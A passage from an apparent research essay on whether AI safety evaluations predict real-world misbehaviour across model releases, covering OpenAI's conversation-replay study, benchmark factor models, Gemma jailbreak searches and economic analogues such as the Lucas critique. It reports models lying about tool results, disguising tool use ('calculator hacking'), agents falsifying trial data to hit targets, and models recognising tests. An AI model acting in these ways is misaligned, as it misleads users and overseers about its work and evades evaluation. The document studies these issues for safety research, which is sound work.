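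Continual learning, in which a model updates its weights while serving users, had not arrived at scale in frontier models by January 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The paper describes a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. If the probability of a harmful answer starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its current value each day, no daily test would detect the change from the day before, but after 180 days the probability would be six times as high.

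Testing the released version more thoroughly would not fix this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes tracking how behaviour changes over many sessions, starting in a sandbox before release.

Traits can also spread between copies of a model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that shared memory will be one route. A crude precedent already exists without shared memory. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

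### Testing the intended setting

An obvious response is for developers to test the system they plan to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that deployers test interacting agents together, even when each has passed its own evaluation. Realistic testing seems to help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's replay of real conversations predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 categories, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately difficult prompts.

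Testing an indicator in its deployment setting is sufficient when one organisation controls the setting and the outcome is common enough to show up in a test. A hospital that fixes the prompt, tools, token limit and group of users can test that exact combination, and retest before changing any part. The test tasks also have to run as long as the real ones.

A general-purpose model has no single intended setting. Three system prompts, five sets of tools, four budgets, three arrangements of agents and three groups of users already make 540 combinations. Testing each factor separately would miss interactions between factors, which the delegation results suggest can be large and vary by model. Customers will also connect tools that did not exist when the model was tested.

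A developer that hosts its own model can reduce the problem by capping budgets, restricting tools and blocking uses it has not tested, but it can't enforce those limits once it has published the weights.

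## What direct tests of transfer have found

A direct test of transfer fits a rule to the indicator readings and outcomes of older models, then checks the rule's predictions against the outcomes of a newer model. Few published studies do this, largely because only the developer can see how often its models misbehave in real use. OpenAI ran this kind of test for four releases in its GPT-5 series and published the results in June 2026 as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

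The outcomes in this study are how often ChatGPT showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use, such as writing hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 graded the responses in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using fixed instructions for each category. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They studied only the "Thinking" version of each model, which reasons before it answers.

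### From test scores to production rates

For nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI also has a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A model's score is the percentage of these prompts that it answers unsafely. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(production rate) = α × log(test score) + β

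The slope α is roughly the percentage change in the production rate for a 1% change in the score, and β sets the overall level. If α is 1, doubling the score doubles the forecast. The uplift regression that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed has a similar form, but here the researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened. They put GPT-5.4's test scores into the lines and got these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses:

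| Category | Test score, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 |
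| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine forecasts came within about a factor of two, which is respectable for lines fitted to only three models. The other two were too low, one by a factor of 16 and the other by a factor of at least 30.

Non-violent wrongdoing means helping with crimes that involve no direct physical violence. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt in this category, but its production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. A fixed set of prompts that earlier models failed may become easier to pass as a developer corrects those particular failures, while users keep making other kinds of requests.

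The forecast of 0.7 also depends partly on the number of prompts in the test. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to each count and one to the number of prompts. A model with no failures therefore gets a lower adjusted score on a longer test. Refitting the line to the published rates gives a slope of about 0.8, and with that slope a forecast of 0.7 implies a test of roughly 300 prompts. With no failures, the forecast would have been about 1.8 on 100 prompts and about 0.3 on 1,000. None of the three older models had scored below 7.7% in this category, so any of these forecasts would have been an extrapolation.

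Sexual content is a clearer case of a change in the relationship between test score and production rate. GPT-5.1 scored 6.6% on the test and had a production rate of 53.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 6.7% and had a rate of 110.2. Each rate is based on roughly a hundred cases or more, so chance in the production counts explains little of this doubling. The data are not enough to tell whether this was concept shift or measurement shift.

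The fitted line for sexual content also sloped the wrong way, at about −1, because higher test scores happened to go with lower production rates among the three older models. When GPT-5.4's test score rose, the line therefore forecast a lower production rate. The line for violent wrongdoing had a negative slope too. Neither slope is plausible as a real relationship, but a procedure that fits every category automatically will still use both.

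All four models scored zero in the extremism category. Any differences between their adjusted scores came only from the number of prompts, so the line did not measure extremism.

### Replaying real conversations

The researchers mainly proposed replacing the test. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Their forecast was the share of these responses that the grader flagged. This method needs no fitted line, but it assumes that replayed conversations produce misbehaviour as often as real ones.

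The nine categories and three changes of model give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes, while Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism, where its score stayed at zero and so couldn't predict any change. The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, with replays predicting the direction of 20 and Challenging Prompts 16.

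Predicting the rate itself is harder. For GPT-5.4, replays forecast the rate better than the fitted lines did in six of nine categories. The researchers also compared replays with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better than the simple forecast's. The less probable a forecast made the observed number of cases, the more heavily the score penalised it.

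Some individual forecasts explain this mixed result (rates are again per 100,000 responses):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
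| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replays predicted that lying about tools would triple, an increase that an assumption of no change would have missed. But they also predicted that harassment and invented facts would fall, and neither did. Replays were closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which group a category will fall into, so it can't use each method where it works best.

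The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Replays predicted that it would become rarer, but it became more common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Yet calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems, because the behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and the researchers found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed it before release.

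The researchers traced most of the large errors to measurement shift by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any gap from the production rate had to come from the replay software, for instance because a tool behaved differently. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of changes in users' messages. If the software had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can repair software, and the researchers say they have since fixed the main suspected fault. They have not yet shown that the repair removes errors like the one for calculator hacking.

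OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error across releases as a factor of 1.5. The full study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, though, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

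The forecasts and the observed rates also relied on the same graders. Both miss any misbehaviour the graders can't recognise, so close agreement is not evidence that such misbehaviour is rare. Grading several of the categories depends on the model's written reasoning being honest, and training can make that reasoning less informative.

### An amended preregistration

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly to keep themselves from adjusting the method after seeing the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in the rival forecasts that had made replays look better by comparison. One was in the calculation for Challenging Prompts, and the other was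 a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Better than last generation's rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Each p is the probability of seeing an average advantage at least as large if the two methods were equally good. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they don't show a clear advantage over either rival method. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts falls just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three versions. The evidence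 that replays beat a conventional test is still fairly weak for predicting rates, but better for predicting the direction of large changes.

### Recognition, old conversations and drift

Replays have a clearer advantage in being hard to recognise as tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from every group of conventional tests, including tests of coding and mathematics.

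The earlier formula for evaluation awareness multiplies the gap in recognition, r − f, by the change in behaviour, m₁ − m₀. If these answers are a fair guide, the gap in recognition is about 0.94 for conventional tests and almost zero for replays. With the same invented misbehaviour rates as before (0.5% when a model believes it is being tested and 2% otherwise), a conventional test would understate the production rate by 1.4 percentage points, while a replay would be off by less than 0.01 points.

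The value of 0.94 is probably too high, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Even so, its written reasoning mentioned being tested far more often in tests for scheming (27%) than in real conversations (0.018%) or replays (0.007%).

Replays can also work with old conversations. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Changes in what people ask seem to make forecasts about ordinary chat only moderately less accurate,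 and outside auditors can use WildChat without OpenAI's help. However, chats from 2023 contain few of the tasks that people now give to agents.

For agents, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, a model trying to identify the real session was right only about half the time. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the replays were also close to its real ones. This suggests the replays are realistic, but it compares a model only with itself. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, but not the later rates needed to test them.

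Production rates also change within a single release, which complicates the idea of a generation. The median variation in weekly rates within a release was larger than the median change between one release and the next, although for the categories that varied most, the change between releases was larger. Users cause some of this drift, but so does OpenAI, which changes system prompts and other settings while a model is in use. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from a two-week window that began a week after its release, so a forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong two months later, even without a new release.

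### Two numbers behind most benchmark scores

The best evidence for stability comes from relationships between benchmarks, which are much easier to study because the scores are public. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. That fills only 23% of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. In simplified form:

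standardised score ≈ a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂

The two a's describe the model and the two b's describe the benchmark. The first a is close to general ability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second a separates models that do relatively well on long documents and coding from those that do relatively well on web research and competition mathematics.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models that share a full set of scores. But those sets are small, and the one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and only 6 models, so a few factors would explain most of the variation in any case. When they hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the lowest error, which is better evidence. Their final method, BenchPress, adds an average level for each model and benchmark, and its median error on hidden scores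 is 4.6 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether the b's estimated on older models still hold for newer ones. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, they revealed a few of the model's scores and predicted the rest from those and data on earlier models only. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of that improvement comes from counting revealed scores as predictions with zero error. This matters because the typical model in this test had only 34 scores. Grok 3 Beta had 21, so with ten revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the hidden scores. Its reported error of 0.5 points is almost meaningless. The three models with more than 60 scores are a better guide. With ten scores revealed, their errors were between 4.2 and 5.7 points, which is still accurate enough for many purposes.

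The relationships become less reliable over time. In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the 84 models by release date and predicted the remaining scores of the newest third after revealing three scores for each. Predictions were worse when they trained on the oldest third of models than when they trained on the middle third (p = 0.002). By contrast, removing all models from the same company made no clear difference.

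An August 2026 refit of BenchPress to a larger collection of 129 models and 253 benchmarks had a median error of 4.4 points. The two-factor pattern therefore still held after several months of new releases. But the refit included the new models, so it doesn't show that the May estimates would have worked on them.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

New frontier models are usually stronger than old ones, and BenchPress was not built for that case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say other methods are better suited when the data include no comparably strong model.

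Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested transfer directly in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They wanted to save money by running a tenth of a benchmark's questions and predicting the full score. Their method picks the most informative questions and fits a regression to the results of 30 models that have already answered every question. They compared it with two alternatives on seven benchmarks. One takes the plain average on randomly chosen questions. The other, AIPW, uses the new model's own answers to estimate how its results relate to those of the older models, then corrects for the estimate's average error.

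| Method | Average error on similar models | Average error on the strongest 30%, fitted on the weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on chosen questions | 1.54 | 10.54 |
| Plain average of random questions | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.89 |

The most accurate method on similar models became the least accurate of the three on stronger ones, with an error nearly seven times as large. It also put 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, up from 8%. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted it on the weaker 70% of models, leaving no gap in ability between these and the remaining models, the error was still 7.58.

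The likely reason is saturation. A much stronger model may answer every chosen question correctly, and the regression was fitted without any examples of how such a model scores on the rest of the benchmark. The random average is less precise, but it doesn't depend on a relationship learned from older models that could fail for newer ones.

When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, the regression's error stayed at about 1.5 points. Together with the BenchPress result on companies, this suggests that a large increase in ability threatens transfer more than a change of developer does, at least for benchmark scores. Analysts who group models into generations by developer could therefore be using the less important distinction.

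These results are consistent with the good BenchPress forecasts, because most of the 27 models had close predecessors in the data and each had some scores of its own. In all of these studies, the methods that held up best took fresh measurements of the new model and relied less on older models' results.

### Safety scores that rise and fall between versions

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared the safety of successive models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave agents 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could meet its quota only by changing their test results. The 12 current models deliberately broke a rule in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. This rate had risen since earlier versions in four model families and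 fallen in five.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search for prompts that get harmful answers from Google's open Gemma models. The search succeeded with 21.3% of its prompts on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Mitra ran it three times per model, and every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs per model are too few for even a perfect separation to be statistically significant, and Mitra doesn't claim that it is.

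These comparisons are good evidence against assuming that each version will be safer than the last, but they show only changes in the indicator's level. Each study measured an indicator for every version but no separate outcome to compare it with. If a model family's violation rate doubles on the benchmark of Li and colleagues, violations in real use may also have doubled, in which case the indicator is working perfectly. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark can't estimate how often incidents happen after release.

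In OpenAI's figures for hateful content, test scores tracked the direction of change in production but not its size. The production rate went from 11.4 for GPT-5 to 38.0 for GPT-5.1, then to 17.8, and then to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The corresponding test scores were 11.7%, 15.9%, 2.1% and 5.7%. The test scores alone would suggest that GPT-5.4 was nearly three times as safe as GPT-5.1, but the two models had similar rates in production.

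In a closer test of transfer, Mitra also took every prompt that the search had kept for one generation, whether or not it had succeeded there, and tried it on the other three. Few worked. On Gemma 3, prompts found with other generations succeeded about 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for prompts found with Gemma 3 itself. The range was about the same on Gemma 1, so a developer that reused an old set of prompts might not have noticed that Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the four. Some of the gap is inevitable because the search keeps whatever works on its target, but the gap is still a reason to search again for each new model.

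### From common failures to severe harm

OpenAI's study covered only outcomes common enough to count, but the harms that matter most to regulators are too rare for that. OpenAI says that replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was less sensitive. It found none, but even if it caught every kind that appeared ten times in the sample, it could rule out only those more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case of a failure that occurs once in ten million.

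The researchers suggest that rare misbehaviour could be estimated better by choosing conversations in which it is more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice. But this method can't reveal a failure that no past conversation would provoke. A severe cyberattack, for example, might need a tool that didn't exist when users wrote the old messages, or an ability that earlier models lacked. The researchers warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to new tools or abilities of this kind.

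The study gives little support for using changes in common misbehaviour to track changes in severe misbehaviour. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, lying about tools tripled and extremist content increased more than fivefold, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. If common failures don't rise and fall together, there isn't much reason to expect a severe one to follow them.

Severe misuse depends partly on ability, which the two factors in BenchPress capture, so a developer may well be able to predict a new model's hacking score from a handful of other scores. Under the earlier invented rule, log-odds = −8 + 0.06 × score, an error of 4.83 points changes the odds of the outcome by only about a third. BenchPress does not test the rule itself, which is the weaker part of the prediction. How a model behaves may also be harder to predict than what it can do. For half of the benchmarks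 that Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked, the correlation with the most closely related benchmark was at least 0.97. The lowest such correlation, 0.62, was for a suite of safety tests, although one suite is weak evidence.

For severe harm, the direct tests mainly show how wrong an untested relationship can be. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart, from the same developer and for the same product, and the outcomes were frequent, but one forecast from test scores was too low by a factor of 16. A developer using a test score to judge the risk of a catastrophe should allow for an error at least that large, because it has no production rate to correct the estimate with.

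## Structural breaks in economics and finance

Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did. They call a lasting change in the relationship between two quantities a structural break, and estimates from before the break mislead afterwards. Economic records go back decades, so economists have better evidence on how often relationships break and what a forecaster can do about it.

### The Lucas critique

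By the early 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. The models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that they could not support that conclusion.

The equations in these models summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. When the policy changes, their best decisions change, and so do the equations. An equation can therefore fit past data perfectly and still mispredict the effects of a new policy.

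Lucas worked through an example in which sellers know the price of their own product but not the general price level. If bread becomes dearer, a baker can't tell whether people want more bread, which is a reason to bake more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. Averaged over all sellers, and slightly simplified, the result is:

output gap = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)  
θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

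The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they think is specific to their product. τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Monetary policy affects σ². When σ² is large, θ is small because sellers attribute most price rises to inflation.

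If inflation has averaged π for years, people expect π, and the equation becomes:

output gap = θβ × inflation − θβπ

An economist who fits a line to data from those years will find a stable slope and intercept, but both depend on the policy. Suppose β is 0.5, τ² is 4, σ² is 1 and π is 2%. Then θ is 0.8, and the line is 0.4 × inflation − 0.8. If the government permanently raises inflation to 6%, the line predicts that output will stay 1.6% above trend. But once people expect 6%, the intercept falls to −2.4 and the gain disappears. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and σ² rises to 12, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.125. This is concept shift, with inflation as the indicator and output as the outcome.

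Such errors can be large. Lucas examined a standard method for estimating how much a tax credit would raise firms' investment in equipment. The method assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent, but a temporary credit gives them a stronger reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave. More realistic delays in investment would probably reduce that figure somewhat.

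Lucas thought short-term forecasting could still work despite this. Forecasters already re-estimated their equations often, ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted the intercept when their recent errors all went in the same direction. People usually take time to adapt to a new policy, so these corrections can keep up. But they can't help someone decide whether to adopt the policy, because there are no errors from it to learn from yet. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position.

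### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a related remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He was discussing the breakdown of relationships between the money supply and the wider economy that central banks relied on to set monetary targets. Goodhart said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reproduced in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique.

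The two ideas also apply to different situations. Goodhart's law applies when someone uses a regularity as a means of control, as when a developer penalises models for mentioning reward hacking in their reasoning. The Lucas critique applies even if nobody tries to influence the indicator. If a developer blocks one method of attack and attackers switch to another, the same hacking score may correspond to a different amount of harm, although nobody has trained the model to change its score. Lucas also supplied a mechanism that, unlike Goodhart's law, sometimes lets an economist calculate the new coefficients from the new policy and the way people form expectations.

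Some evidence suggests that targeting matters. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a comparison of several measures of the money supply across developed economies. In each country, the measure the central bank targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures it didn't target. But central banks don't choose their targets at random, so some of that difference may have existed before the targeting began.

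### Mortgage models before the financial crisis

A much more detailed case comes from American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Rating agencies and investors used statistical models to predict how many of these loans would default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) uses data on loans issued between 1997 and 2006 to examine why the models did so badly.

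Over those years, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors as tradable securities, a process called securitisation. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues treated 1997 to 2000 as the low-securitisation period, when the share averaged about 35%, and 2001 onwards as the high-securitisation period, when it averaged about 70%.

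Selling loans gave lenders less reason to collect information that investors couldn't check. A borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value are "hard" information, which an investor can check. Whether the borrower is about to lose a job is "soft" information, which a loan officer might learn in an interview but can't prove to anyone else. Interviews cost money, but they help a lender that keeps the loan avoid losses. If the lender sells the loan instead, the price it gets is based only on the hard information.

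Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores. Ninety of them have a 4% chance of defaulting and ten have a 50% chance, and a lender can tell them apart only by interviewing them. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects the ten has a default rate of 4%. A lender that skips the interviews has a rate of 8.6%. The credit scores are correct in both cases, but the same score corresponds to more than twice the default rate at the second lender.

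Interest rates changed as this account predicts. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates, which left plenty of room for a loan officer's judgement. By 2006, they explained almost 50%.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to the loans from 1997 to 2000, using only hard information, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults within two years for the loans issued in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model predicted about 6%. The errors then grew, as the table shows in percentage points:

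| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model removed less than half of the error, and even that overstates what a forecaster could have done at the time, because the refitted model for 2005 used two-year default records for loans issued in 2004, which nobody could have had until the end of 2006.

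The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios and, from 2003, for those who provided little documentation of their income or assets. These are the borrowers a lender would have learned the most about from an interview. The direction of the error was also predictable from the lenders' incentives. When lenders screen less, they approve more borrowers who look good on paper but are likely to default, so a model from the earlier period should underestimate defaults.

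Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, account for a good part of the error in the last two years. But about half of the error remained when the model was given the actual change in prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known (last column of the table). Falling prices also cannot explain the errors for loans issued in 2004 or earlier, because the national index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

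As a control, the researchers used earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The average error was close to zero, which supports their explanation. However, they had no figures on how much each lender securitised, so they could compare years but not lenders. Default models have also failed in a period with almost no private securitisation of mortgages, so securitisation can't be the only reason they fail.

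Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe lenders' incentive to issue loans that rate well on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics look bad. AI developers could face a similar incentive if regulators judge models only by a fixed set of test scores. A developer would then have less reason to gather other evidence, such as through a long internal investigation, because doing so could only delay a release.

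### How common breaks are

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, the working version of a 1996 journal article, looked for structural breaks in the US economy. They took 76 monthly series from 1959 to 1993, such as industrial production and interest rates, and examined how well each one predicted each of the others, which gave 5,700 relationships. One test rejected stability in over 70% of them, though it should reject it in only about 10% of stable relationships. Two other tests rejected it in about 60%, but tests based on accumulated forecast errors rejected it in far fewer, so the share found unstable depends on the kind of instability a test can detect.

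In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, a later study of seven countries, Stock and Watson (2003) asked whether an indicator that works in one period also works in the next. The indicators were asset prices, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They judged that an indicator worked if it improved on a forecast made only from past values of inflation or output.

Overall, an indicator's success at forecasting in 1971–84 was almost useless for predicting whether it would succeed in 1985–99. For inflation a year ahead, about a quarter of the indicators that succeeded in the first period succeeded again in the second, compared with nearly two-fifths of those that had failed. Past success helped slightly for output, where about a third of the earlier successes succeeded again, compared with just under a quarter of the earlier failures.

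Chance alone can't explain how much the indicators' relative accuracy changed between periods. When Stock and Watson simulated economies with stable relationships, the changes were much smaller than in the real data, where the middle half of them covered a range about three times as wide. Statistical significance over the full period didn't identify the reliable indicators. For AI, this is a reason to be cautious about a benchmark that correlates strongly with harm across existing models but has never predicted harm for a later one.

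### Forecasting after a break

Dropping the data from before a break removes the bias they introduce, but it also makes the estimate noisier because fewer observations remain. Suppose the true average of some quantity moves from 10 to 11, single observations have a standard deviation of 5, and there are 90 observations from before the break and 10 from after it. The average of the last 10 has a typical error of 1.6. The average of all 100 is biased towards the old value, but its typical error is only 1.0. If the true average had moved to 13 instead, the typical errors would be 1.6 and 2.7, respectively, and using only the last 10 would be better. The two estimates are equally accurate when the true average moves by about 1.7.

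Stock and Watson's earlier study compared 16 forecasting methods on its 5,700 relationships. Some used fixed coefficients, some used windows of the last 10 or 20 years, and some allowed the coefficients to drift. Despite the instability, methods with fixed coefficients or with regular re-estimation on all the data gave the best forecasts in 57% of cases. Fixed coefficients occasionally did very badly, so re-estimating on all the data was safer. The windows and the more flexible methods usually did no better than re-estimating on all the data.

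Averaging forecasts from different indicators worked better than trying to pick the right one. In the 2003 study, taking the median forecast seemed to avoid the worst of the instability. If five indicators predict inflation of 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 7.0%, the last because its relationship with inflation has broken, the median is still 2.1%. The median doesn't help if most of the indicators break together. The median of several mortgage models would have failed if they had all used only hard information, and the median of several safety tests will fail if a model recognises them all as tests.

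Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommends checking forecasts directly instead of looking for breaks in a model's coefficients, because such a break is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For example, forecasts can get worse while the coefficients stay the same if the economy becomes more volatile. Expert judgement doesn't remove the need for these checks. The US Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters both predicted too little inflation during the 1970s and too much for the two decades after 1980.

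### Replies to the critique

Frequent breaks don't show that Lucas's mechanism causes most of them. The breaks that Stock and Watson found in their 5,700 relationships were concentrated around 1974–75 and 1980–81. The earlier breaks followed a jump in oil prices, and the later ones followed both a change in US monetary policy and another jump in oil prices. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, and generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. But major policy changes are rare and often coincide with other shocks, so failing to find the effect is only weak evidence against it.

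Roughly 30% to 40% of the 5,700 relationships passed even the tests that rejected stability most often, depending on the test. Many breaks also did little harm to forecasts. In half of all cases, re-estimating on all the data gave a mean squared error within 1.4% of the best method's. These forecasts were for only one month ahead, the kind Lucas expected to hold up. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a forecast for a minor version of an existing model.

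A successful policy can also hide a relationship that still exists. Rossi notes that if policymakers offset every predictable change in a variable, a statistical model may no longer predict it. Suppose developers give models with higher hacking scores stronger safeguards, just strong enough to keep harm constant. Score and harm will then be uncorrelated in the data. An analyst who concluded that the scores didn't matter and removed the safeguards would make the mistake Lucas described.

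### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Economics and finance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What plays the part of the policy | A central bank's rule, or the practice of selling loans | Training methods, safeguards and rules tied to test scores |
| Who or what adapts | Households, firms and lenders | Developers, users and attackers, as well as the model itself during training |
| Individual observations | About 115,000 loans by 2000 in the mortgage study | About 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study of production rates |
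| Separate periods or generations | Two levels of securitisation | Four releases |
| Time until outcomes arrive | Two years for mortgage defaults | Days or weeks for common misbehaviour, possibly never for severe harm |

The two rows of counts are the most important for transfer. More loans from 1997 to 2000 would have made the old default model more precise, but no more accurate for 2006. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can even make predictions worse by mixing data from different periods. Similarly, collecting more conversations with a single AI model would make a risk indicator more precise for that model, but no more accurate for the next generation.

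Harms can take time to appear in both finance and AI, but AI models change faster. Mortgage defaults took two years to appear. At the three-month pace from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, developers would release about eight more models before a harm with the same delay could be measured.

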